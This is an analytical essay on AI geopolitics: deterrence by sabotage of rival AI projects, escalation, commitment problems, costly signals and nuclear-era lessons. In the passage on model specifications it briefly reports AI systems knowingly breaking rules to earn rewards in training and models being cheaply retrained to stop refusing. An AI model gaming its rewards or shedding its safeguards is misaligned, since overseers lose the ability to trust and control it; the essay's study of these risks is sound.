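Suppose a state would gain 10 from a successful bid for AI dominance. If a failed bid would lose it only the project, a loss of 1, its rival needs about a 91% chance of stopping the bid to deter it. If a failed bid would bring national destruction, a loss of 1,000, a chance of about 1% is enough. Nuclear deterrence can work with a doubtful threat because the loss is so large, but a threat of sabotage alone has to be close to certain.

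Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr raised a related difficulty in a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a state that gives up its project under threat loses it just as surely as if a rival had destroyed it. If so, L is 0, and only the certainty of sabotage would deter. L is in fact slightly above 0, because a state that stops early saves the money it would have spent and avoids any wider damage, but it may well be small.

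The example leaves out the danger of the AI itself. In Papenhausen's model, with D at 100, building against a paused rival is worth 4.5 if the risk of catastrophe is 5%, and the rival then needs only an 82% chance of stopping the bid. If the risk is 8%, building is worth 1.2 and the rival needs only a 55% chance. Threats of sabotage are thus most useful against a government that is already nervous about AI, and least useful against one that thinks the danger is a hoax.

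Holding back may also be worth less than 0. If a state would lose 10 to its rival whether it held back or tried and failed, the required chance of stopping an attempt would rise from 91% to 95%. Being able to try repeatedly doesn't change the calculation if each failure does the state the same harm, because later attempts are no more worthwhile than the first. But a government that overrates its chances may try anyway. If its rival had a 91% chance of stopping each attempt, there would be a 38% chance that at least one of five got through. A state might also learn from each attack how to withstand the next.

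Escalation matters more, because it can deter the attacker. Suppose sabotage might start a war in which each side would lose 1,000, and that the attacker would lose 10 if the builder succeeded. The table shows the lowest risk of war that would deter the builder, and the highest risk at which the attacker would still carry out its threat. In the last column, the attacker would lose 100 instead of 10 if the builder succeeded.

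| Chance that sabotage stops the project | Risk of war that deters the builder | Highest risk the attacker accepts | Highest risk if defeat costs it 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.67% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.45% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.9% | 9% |

If sabotage works only 30% of the time and the loss from defeat is set at 10, any risk of war large enough to deter the builder also deters the attacker. A risk that deters only the builder becomes possible once sabotage works about 48% of the time, or 9% if the attacker considers defeat ten times worse. Hendrycks and his co-authors are therefore right to start from the fear of losing everything. Without that fear, a state's threat to risk war over a rival's data centres would be hard to believe.

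One objection is that MAIM has no equilibrium, because the prize of superintelligence may be infinite and no threat of sabotage can outweigh it. If the prize were infinite, only certain failure would deter a state from bidding, but by the same reasoning no finite danger, including nuclear war, could deter anybody. If the prize is finite, a high enough chance of being stopped would deter a state. Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and actions, and finite payoffs, has an equilibrium if players may choose at random. It matters more whether states show restraint in the equilibrium they reach, and in Root's opening game they don't.

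### Seeing the danger and choosing when to act

A state can only stop a project it knows about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, which are easiest to count, may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Progress may also be spread across many laboratories and come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. A government that catches foreign spies in its laboratories can't easily tell whether they came to check on its progress or to steal its research.

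A state that misses a rival's bid for superintelligence may lose everything, but acting on a false alarm may start a needless war. False alarms could easily be more common than missed bids. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it were and 10% of the time if it weren't. An alarm would then have only a 32% chance of being real. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also describes a spiral in which a state attacks first because it expects its rival to attack on suspicion.

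Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anybody adopts MAIM. They argue that frightened states with poor information may attack even without it, and that MAIM would at least give them agreed warnings, gradual responses and inspections. They are right about the source of the danger, but MIRI points out that the remedy is circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. They would have to make their first threats when they knew least, or threaten something other than dangerous AI projects.

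Even with perfect information, states would still have to decide when to act. A nuclear attack is a single event, but AI improves in steps, none of which may seem worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that one clear line is the point at which AI systems conduct AI research entirely by themselves rather than assisting people. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could react, and that superintelligence might follow too quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point.

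The events of 2026 support the critics on this point. METR found a speed-up at Anthropic in which AI mainly assisted people, so a rival that waited for fully autonomous research before acting would not have responded to any of it. MIRI prefers a much earlier line, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Such a line would be easier to monitor, but it would delay some of the benefits of AI, and states would have to accept it before the danger was obvious.

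Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies. Delaney notes that Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but would probably be bolder if NATO countries never shot any down. These are good examples of ambiguity discouraging a large, sudden provocation, but ambiguity is less useful against a state that advances a little at a time and watches for a reaction.

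### Delay and escalation

MIRI expects sabotage to slow AI projects rather than stop them. It cites the precedent of Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed some uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of its potential targets. In two tabletop exercises on superintelligence, the teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both sides continued more slowly.

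A delay can still be useful. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a state determined to race would have to spend money on protecting its project, and might turn to less dangerous research methods. It would also reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM adds that the gap between rivals threatens the weaker side, so a delay helps if it lets that side catch up. These are reasonable arguments for using sabotage to buy time, but they don't show that the threat of sabotage would deter a state from racing, because a state that expects only a delay can still hope to win.

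If sabotage achieves too little, a state may turn to stronger measures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are sympathetic to deterrence, warn that better protection could one day defeat every kind of sabotage short of missile strikes. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of those strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might also be able to prevent the attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in a passage of their commentary that Mazarr quotes.

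The target of sabotage may also have deterrent threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might decide that it would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague warnings can deter, but if the threat works as well as they say, it should also deter China from sabotaging American AI.

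To limit the danger of escalation, they propose a ladder of responses. A state would begin with small, deniable acts, leaving time for a settlement before anybody fired a missile. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. Even if they are right, this argument makes war less likely only if the sabotaged state accepts it.

Wildeford and Delaney wrote that people saw missile attacks on data centres as "beyond the pale". Since then, Iran and the United States have attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (August 2026). Iran said it had struck an Amazon site in Bahrain for a second time because Amazon supplied cloud services to American military intelligence. The taboo is therefore weaker than it looked. But the attacks are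 little evidence of whether China would strike data centres in Virginia or Texas, because they were part of an ordinary war, Iran has no nuclear weapons, and neither side was trying to stop the other from building superintelligence.

Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres are better evidence of what an attack can achieve. Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September, months after the strikes, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). But cloud companies can usually move data and computing to other sites, so the loss of a building need not end the work done in it. A very large training run would be harder to move. The strikes did not end the Gulf's AI ambitions either. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, judges that Iran failed in its aim of making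 the Emirates hesitate, although Egypt Independent found foreign companies and their insurers growing warier. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* urges Washington to adopt a clear policy of deterring attacks on data centres, which would make MAIM harder to carry out against the United States.

### Whether governments believe in it

MAIM works only if the threatened state believes that its rival knows about its project, considers it deadly and would risk war to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that these beliefs exist. Governments treat training an AI model as normal business, and they may not be sure enough that superintelligence would be decisive to risk a war over it. Washington might also take a Chinese warning for a bluff. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that doubts about whether today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence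 are more common among influential people in China than in the United States.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and cyber forces already prepare for such conflicts, and that analysts in both capitals can follow the argument. Ideas about what is normal can also change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. These points make it plausible that governments will come to believe in MAIM, but not that they will do so in time. Mazarr found early in 2026 that American officials assumed they could stay ahead, while most Chinese experts saw a gradual competition with no decisive defeat in sight. When Trump refused in September to slow AI development, he gave no sign of worrying that China might wreck American data centres.

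If superintelligence arrives gradually, threats of sabotage may be unnecessary as well as dangerous. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. In case the promise failed, each would hide, disperse and harden its systems until no attacker could expect to get away with a first strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Both proposals contradict MAIM's advice to leave AI projects exposed. Which advice is better depends on how quickly a lead could become decisive, because hardened data centres make a surprise attack less tempting but also protect a state that is rushing to build superintelligence.

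### A form of rational restraint

Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as more realistic than voluntary restraint, and in one respect it requires less of governments. A state only has to expect that a bid for superintelligence would fail and leave it worse off. It doesn't have to fear losing control of AI, or trust its rival to fear that. But holding back for this reason is still rational restraint. The threat of sabotage changes the payoffs, but the state still has to judge them correctly. In the example where L is 1, a government that put its chance of being stopped at 80% when it was really 95% would mistakenly go ahead.

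The state making the threats needs restraint too. It must leave harmless projects alone even when its information is poor, yet be willing to risk war to stop a dangerous one. According to Delaney, if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate, so China would have to limit its own AI development as well. Each side would also have to leave its own projects open to attack, which is a lot to ask of governments that are assumed to be unable to trust each other to pause.

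Sabotage could replace restraint in building AI only if it reliably stopped states that wanted to build it. The evidence suggests that sabotage delays projects instead. Even if it were reliable, a state that lost its project would still have to choose whether to retaliate.

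## Whether a leading state can promise not to exploit its lead

A rival has less reason to sabotage a leading state's AI project if it believes the leader won't use superintelligence against it. The leader could promise not to, and might mean it, but it would have to keep that promise after becoming strong enough to break it safely. This is a commitment problem: a state can't make its promise believable because it will later benefit from breaking it. Such a problem can cause a war even between rational governments that know everything about each other.

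### Why well-informed states may still fight

War destroys lives and property, so there should always be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach it. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and may gain by bluffing. Another is that one side may later become able to overturn the settlement. Robert Powell developed the second argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which Patell and Guest cite as the standard account of how a shift in power can lead fully informed states to war.

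Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, and one of them is in decline. Let p be its strength now, measured as the share of the benefit it can expect to win by fighting. Let p′ be its strength in the next period, c the cost of war to each side, and δ the discount factor. Averaged over time, fighting now is worth p − c to the declining state. The most its rival can offer instead is the whole benefit in the present period, which has a weight of 1 − δ. From then on the rival will concede only p′ − c, because that is enough to keep a weakened state from fighting. The declining state therefore attacks now if:

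p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ − c)

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the state's loss from fighting is 0.1. If its strength is about to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in one step, fighting is worth 0.4 and the best peaceful offer is worth 0.1, so it attacks. If its strength will fall only to 0.45 and stay there, the best offer is worth 0.415 and peace is possible. Peace is no longer possible if its strength will fall below about 0.43.

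Each side in this example gets 0.4 from fighting, so both would do better with a lasting even split. The rising state would gladly promise one. But once its rival's strength has fallen to 0.1, the rival would gain nothing from war, and the rising state would have no reason to keep sharing. Both governments can foresee this, so better information wouldn't help.

The speed of the decline matters more than its size. A fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight steps of 0.05 need not cause a war, because the rising state can compensate the declining state before each step. It would have to hand over 85% of the benefit in the first period, which no American government is likely to offer China. If progress were twice as fast, with steps of 0.1, even the whole benefit would not be enough. The best offer would be worth 0.37, and the declining state would attack.

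### Signals that cost something

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince China that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten China's survival. Words alone are weak evidence, as with a promise to pause. A costly signal is an action whose price either reveals something about a government's intentions or changes what it later stands to gain. Patell and Guest take four kinds from the political scientist Kai Quek, here with one example of each:

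| Signal | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Losing its reputation after a public pledge |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Placing assets with a third party |

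Superintelligence creates two difficulties for any signal that a leading state will not exploit its lead. Patell and Guest call the first the power-shift problem. The signal has to hold for a future United States that is far stronger than today's, and a fine that would hurt now might be trivial once AI had multiplied the size of the economy. The second is the type-shift problem, in which a government's aims change. Voters may replace its leaders, or leaders who never wished to dominate anyone may develop that wish when they find that they can.

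In Patell and Guest's model, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and China then decides whether to attack. If China attacks, each side loses c. If China holds back, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. If it does, China loses V_B, which is more than c, while an aggressive government gains V_D and a restrained one gains nothing. For illustration, V_D could be 10, V_B 100 and c 20, where the 20 could represent a 2% risk of a war in which each side would lose 1,000.

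Sunk costs don't help China tell a restrained government from an aggressive one. A restrained government would accept a cost of up to 20 to avoid an attack that would cost it 20. An aggressive one would accept up to 30, because avoiding the attack also lets it gain 10 later. An aggressive government would therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained one would accept. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state bears them whether or not it keeps its word.

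Tying hands can work, because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its promise. If the penalty m is at least V_D, here 10, even an aggressive government keeps the promise. Both kinds of government agree to the penalty and neither exploits its lead, so China no longer needs to know which kind it faces, though it still can't tell. Reducible costs work under the same condition.

Accepting a penalty reveals a government's intentions only in special circumstances. An aggressive government must be so afraid of leaving its lead unused, perhaps because China might catch up, that it would rather fight at once. In the model, this fear must lower its payoff by at least c (20 in the example), and the penalty must be at least V_D + c (30 in the example). A restrained government then accepts the penalty, and an aggressive one refuses it. China attacks a government that refuses, so the signal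 keeps the peace only if the United States was already restrained.

It is hard to see what penalty would be large enough to hold a leading state to a promise not to exploit its lead. A president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty and count on voters and allies to punish a breach. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that such penalties can make assurances credible. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if they expected to benefit. Allies usually punish a state by treating it worse in later dealings, and a state with a decisive advantage might not care. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough.

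### When intentions change

A restrained American government could make the promise, but an aggressive one might be in office by the time the United States gains its advantage. If China waits, its expected loss is the chance that American intentions change, multiplied by V_B. If it attacks, it loses c. Patell and Guest conclude that China will hold back only if that chance is at most c/V_B, which is 20% in the example.

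The 20% limit applies only to the chance that a later government would gain more from dominance than it would lose from the penalty the United States accepted. Patell and Guest's formula omits this qualification. A penalty of 12 deters any government that would gain 10 from dominance, including one elected after the promise, so China need not worry about that change of government. A government that would gain 50 would break the promise and accept the penalty. If such a government had a 5% chance of taking office each year and then stayed in power, the chance that one was in power would reach about 23% after five years, which is above the limit.

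American commitments have not always survived a change of government. The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under President Nixon in 1972 and left it under President George W. Bush in 2002. But a promise about superintelligence might not need to last that long. Patell and Guest note that if a rival expects to catch up in AI or gain some other strategic advantage, the promise has to hold only until it does.

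### Ways to bind a future government

Some of the measures Patell and Guest propose are fairly ordinary. Regular talks would let American officials repeat their assurances as governments changed and see whether China was becoming alarmed. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand more control over the use of force, so that a president who exploited a lead would have to defy Congress openly.

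The law would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress about war covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week. A first strike by AI-designed weapons might meet neither condition. Under current law, a president can also limit notice of some covert operations to eight members of Congress. The Trump administration maintained that it didn't need congressional approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, so Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that Congress would stop a president.

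A newer proposal is for American developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave, so that the systems would refuse to help destroy a foreign state. This would signal good intentions even if the rule were easy to remove, and the US government could make removal harder by requiring audits and a public procedure.

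A rule against planning attacks would be a guarantee only if every American AI system always obeyed it, and current training methods can't ensure that. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that have knowingly broken rules to earn rewards in training. Anyone who has a copy of a model can also cheaply train it to stop refusing. Even a system that would never plan an attack might invent a technology that made one possible, or help build a successor without the rule.

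Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation of AI to pass the rule on to the next. But developers would have to build systems whose goals nobody could change, and many researchers think the ability to change an AI's goals is essential to preventing accidents. A measure meant to reassure China about American intentions could therefore increase the risk of losing control of AI, which threatens China as well.

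The United States could back its promise by placing valuable assets in escrow with an independent third party, and it would lose them if it broke its word. Money is a poor choice, because Washington could wait until it got its deposit back and then attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips housed in another country. Americans could keep using the chips remotely while the arrangement lasted, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States exploited its lead.

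They add that a deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government might be too large for any government to agree to, and that a state with superintelligence might take its chips back by force. To do so, it would have to overpower the host and its main target at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf suggest that the host would also have to worry about other attackers. Losing the chips might no longer matter if the AI running on them had already designed the weapons that Washington needed.

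Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", an idea they take from the engineer Eric Drexler for weapons that can be used only in defence. For example, a missile might disable itself on entering Chinese airspace. Locks on nuclear weapons show that such technical limits are possible, though those locks stop unauthorised individuals, not the armed forces as a whole. China would have to be sure that the limits were real, that they covered most of the American arsenal, and that nobody could feed the weapons false information about whether an attack had begun. A simple geographical limit is harder to cheat than a rule against striking first, because it depends only on the weapon's location.

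Weapons limited to defence may still be a threat. A missile shield that stopped every Chinese warhead would never have to strike first, but it would leave China unable to retaliate if the United States attacked with other weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences for this reason. Active shields would therefore reassure China only if they left its deterrent intact or covered nearly everything else the United States could use against it.

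The last proposal is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if sensors detect an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare it with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a complaint by one participant would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A switch that nobody could override might disable American defences in response to a false alarm or evidence faked by a rival. If officials could override it, they could do so during a real first strike. An aggressive government might also avoid the penalty by building new systems without the switch.

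Patell and Guest acknowledge how speculative escrow, active shields and automatic penalties are. They think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today, and far from obvious that it should. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds that national pride, or the fear of seeming unpatriotic, may keep leaders from giving up sovereignty even when global coordination requires it. American rhetoric also suggests reluctance to accept such limits. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance".

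### Reassuring a rival in part

Patell and Guest doubt that these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to exploit it. They argue that real governments are much less certain. China may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will obtain it, or that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If so, a promise only has to keep China's fear below the level at which attacking seems better than waiting.

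With the values used above, China attacks if it puts the chance of being "trampled" above 20%. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States will gain it if it is, and an 80% chance that Washington would then exploit it. Together these make the chance of being trampled 24%, so China attacks. If American measures lower the chance of exploitation from 80% to 60%, the chance of being trampled falls to 18% and China waits. If China were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, it would attack unless Washington could lower the chance of exploitation to 20%.

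This is a good argument for starting early. As superintelligence comes closer, China may become surer that a decisive advantage is possible and that the United States will get it. If both estimates rose to 90%, Washington would have to bring the third, that it would exploit the advantage, down to about 25%. Measures that reassure an uncertain rival may therefore stop working when the danger is greatest. Some could also alarm China. Patell and Guest warn that it might take new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that the United States expects to have such weapons soon.

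Private companies complicate the promise further because they, not the government, are building the most advanced AI. Washington has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million each. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. To reassure Beijing, a promise by the president would probably have to cover what these companies build.

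A promise about intentions does not address the fear that the leader will lose control of its AI. Suppose China puts that risk at 5% and the harm from a catastrophe at 100. It will then attack if it sees more than about a 16% chance that an American government that kept control would exploit its lead, compared with 20% if there were no risk of losing control. If China puts the risk of losing control at 20%, the expected harm from a catastrophe alone equals the harm from attacking, and any suspicion of American motives is enough to make it attack. In that case, Washington would also have to show that its AI was safe.

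### How likely is a preventive war?

Opinions differ widely on how likely AI is to cause a war. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme and Zachary Burdette and colleagues' 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, at the other. Karl Mueller, one of Burdette's co-authors, explains some of the reasons for doubt in Perry World House's collection of essays. He argues that AI would have to give a government a motive for war, and the government would also have to decide that attacking was worth the risk.

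Mueller thinks Chinese leaders may not have a motive to bomb American laboratories. They might be content to let Americans reach AGI first if they expected China to use it better. Spying on the laboratories would then serve them better than bombing them. They might also doubt that Washington could effectively use a system owned by a private company.

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could lead to war, but they also see reasons why it might not. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it, and an attack on a nuclear power's AI programme might fail or escalate. In the example, if attacking carried a 10% risk of a war that did China 1,000 units of harm, it would be as bad for China as certain domination, so China would have no reason to attack however suspicious it was.

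Fearon writes, in the same collection as Mueller's essay, that even superintelligence could not disarm a nuclear power. This view also counts against preventive war. If he is right, p′ in the bargaining model would not fall very far, so the theory he helped to found gives little reason to expect a war over AI between the United States and China.

These arguments apply less strongly to covert attacks than to open war. Mueller notes that if a state would lose very little by attacking, it may try even with a tiny chance of success. Suppose a deniable cyberattack would mean a loss of 1 for China and have a 5% chance of stopping the American project. The attack would be worthwhile if China saw more than a 20% chance of being trampled, which is also the threshold for an attack that would mean a loss of 20 but was certain to succeed. Such a cyberattack could start a war that neither government had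 planned.

Rendall and colleagues also think an open attack is possible. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they suggest that a state might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so competition over AI could also turn a crisis over the island into a war. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and sees more danger in a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

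Governments' beliefs about superintelligence may matter more than its actual capabilities. Mueller makes this point in his essay, and an exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* offers some support. Participants considered how the United States should respond if China reached AGI first. How much they thought China would gain from being first influenced how seriously they took responses that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity favoured acting against China's progress. The exercise is only weak evidence of what a government would do when war was a real possibility, but it suggests officials could come to favour risky measures before anybody knew whether a decisive advantage was possible.

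A deliberate war over AI alone looks unlikely at present. But doubts about such a war come largely from a few researchers connected with RAND, and some rest on assumptions about timing. In 2025, Mueller didn't expect AGI before the 2030s and thought that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. METR's evidence that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed makes it less safe to assume that AGI is that far off, though it doesn't show that armies will adapt any faster.

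### Making second place safer

Mazarr expects AI to shift the balance of power too gradually to tempt either country into a preventive war. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, and sooner in some fields than in others. Biology and strategic decision-making may be too complex for even a very intelligent system to master quickly. Discoveries will need testing and new products will need factories, so many advantages may take years to appear. He concludes that neither country is likely to face a moment when it must act or accept defeat.

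In the bargaining model, this kind of decline need not lead to war if each step is small and the two sides can adjust to it. Mazarr worries more about separate dangers, such as engineered diseases, cyberattacks on infrastructure and AI systems that cause harm by themselves. If the two sides attacked each other's data centres, it would do little about most of these.

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI, and would work together against threats they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Washington would also limit how it used its new capabilities, so that other countries would not think it meant to subjugate them. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust to rely on promises alone, so he also calls for better intelligence about foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling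 decisively behind, and preparations to protect society against attacks and accidents.

Staying level with a rival is a more dependable safeguard than a promise, because a state without a large lead has little to exploit. But staying level without appearing to race is difficult, particularly if neither government knows how close the other is to a breakthrough. Mazarr's plan also depends heavily on gradual progress. He hopes that intelligence, assurances and resilience would reduce the disruption if one state suddenly gained a lead, but only resilience would limit what the leading state could do.

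Frelinger and Mueller rely less on promises. Under their "rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whichever country came first. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) presents resilience as a central part of a competitive strategy, and this framing may appeal more to a government that sees restraint as a concession.

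In Patell and Guest's model, this sort of preparation lowers V_B, the loss from being on the losing side. If V_B fell from 100 to 40 and attacking still meant a loss of 20, the lagging state would tolerate a 50% chance that the leader would exploit its advantage, up from 20%. The leader would probably also gain less from exploiting it, so a smaller penalty would make its promise credible. In the bargaining model, keeping p′ at 0.45 instead of 0.1 would prevent the war.

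The state that is behind is the one that needs resilience, however. American defences make Washington less likely to attack if China takes the lead. If the United States leads, as it does now, China's resilience matters more, and few American politicians would want to strengthen it. Washington could at least avoid weakening it, for example by limiting missile defences again. China could also protect itself, though not necessarily in ways that Washington would like. Fearon believes that American missile defences and the withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped prompt Russia to develop Poseidon, a long-range, autonomous nuclear torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

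## Whether governments decide as the models assume

The models treat Washington and Beijing as two players who each weigh up a situation and choose. They ask four things of a government:

- It acts as one, so nobody under its authority builds after it has decided to pause.
- Its beliefs about the danger, the prize and its rival are roughly right.
- It has time to work out its best course before it must act.
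- Its rival knows all this, and can therefore predict what it will do.

No government fully meets these conditions, but a model can still be useful if governments come close. The history of nuclear weapons is the best evidence of how close they come when a mistake could be fatal.

### A state as a single actor

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan debated whether the world would be safer if more countries had the bomb. Much of their disagreement was about who really controls it.

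Waltz thought nuclear weapons make leaders careful because the result of a nuclear war is easy to foresee. Leaders with conventional forces may gamble on a quick victory, but leaders facing a nuclear power only have to see that a few surviving warheads could destroy their own cities. Waltz concluded that any government that wants to survive will keep tight control of its weapons, and that it can do so fairly easily because a small force is enough to deter.

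Sagan replied that military organisations, rather than "states", look after the weapons. These organisations follow routines, defend their budgets and hide their mistakes. He expected officers to be more likely than civilians to favour preventive war, and he expected accidents in any system too complex for its operators to foresee every failure. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described how the US Air Force test-launched a long-range missile from California during the Cuban missile crisis because the launch was on its schedule. Soviet leaders could have mistaken it for an attack, but did not.

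Waltz could point out that none of these accidents had led to nuclear war, and Sagan could reply that some had come close. Even if Waltz was right about nuclear weapons, his argument is less reassuring about AI. It depends on the danger being obvious to every leader, and the American president calls the danger of losing control of AI a hoax. Sagan's argument applies more easily to AI, because private companies build the most advanced systems and their engineers are not in any military chain of command.

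Some of Sagan's strongest cases are crises in which national leaders want peace but someone far below them could start a war. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near the line where the US Navy was stopping ships bound for Cuba. The Americans didn't know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. The Soviet submarines in the area suffered extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents. The Americans dropped small explosive charges to force B-59 to the surface. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but the message apparently never reached the crew.

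The magazine Peace News compares three Soviet officers' accounts of a submarine incident during the Cuban Missile Crisis. All three say that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo, then changed his mind and ordered the submarine to surface. On an ordinary voyage, two officers' approval would have been enough to fire the torpedo, according to The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. By coincidence, Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was also on board and entitled to a say. One of the three officers, Vadim Orlov, credited him with calming Savitsky down.

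The danger continued at the surface. In an account reported by the National Security Archive, Arkhipov recalled in 1997 that an American plane had blinded the men on the bridge with its searchlights. He thought the captain could have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, after which nobody would have stopped to ask whether the plane had been firing at the submarine or around it. Another officer remembered tracer bullets, but the writer Tara Ross, drawing on the work of the historian Serhii Plokhy, explains that the plane was dropping flares to light up the area.

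Historians disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing. The warhead needed some preparation, and Arkhipov himself played down the danger. The Soviet navy also deserves credit for not letting any captain fire the torpedo alone. But neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have prevented a launch at that moment, and Kennedy didn't know that one was possible.

### Races that no leader chose

Even when leaders are in full control, a government can arrive at a policy that none of them supports. Suppose three senior American officials agree that the country should race to superintelligence only if China is racing, the danger is tolerable and a lead would be decisive. In this invented example, each official doubts a different one of these claims:

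| | Is China racing? | Is the danger tolerable? | Would a lead be decisive? | Should the country race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Official C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The three unanimously reject racing if they vote on it directly, but they race if they settle each question by majority and then act on the answers. Governments often decide question by question. Intelligence agencies assess the rival, technical experts assess the danger, and the armed forces assess the military value. A president who receives three majority views may never learn that none of the people who wrote them would choose to race.

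Racing is also the default. A company can train a larger model without a government decision, whereas a binding pause needs many people's consent. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of the president and two-thirds of the Senate. If a pause needed the agreement of four people or bodies, each 80% likely to agree and deciding independently, the chance of a pause would be only 41%. A country can therefore keep building even when most of its leaders would prefer to stop.

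Companies also race each other within each country, which is why the heads of the main American developers asked for a joint slowdown. The more developers there are, the harder a joint slowdown is to achieve. In Papenhausen's model, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, a state had to be 40% confident that its rival would pause. If a developer needed the same confidence that all four of its rivals would pause, and they decided independently, it would have to think each of them about 80% likely to do so.

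A government can solve this problem at home by forcing all its companies to stop, whereas no one has that power over states. To do so, it has to know what the companies are building and be willing to anger them. It also has to believe their rivals abroad will stop, and much of what it hears about foreign progress may come from companies that stand to gain or lose from what it concludes.

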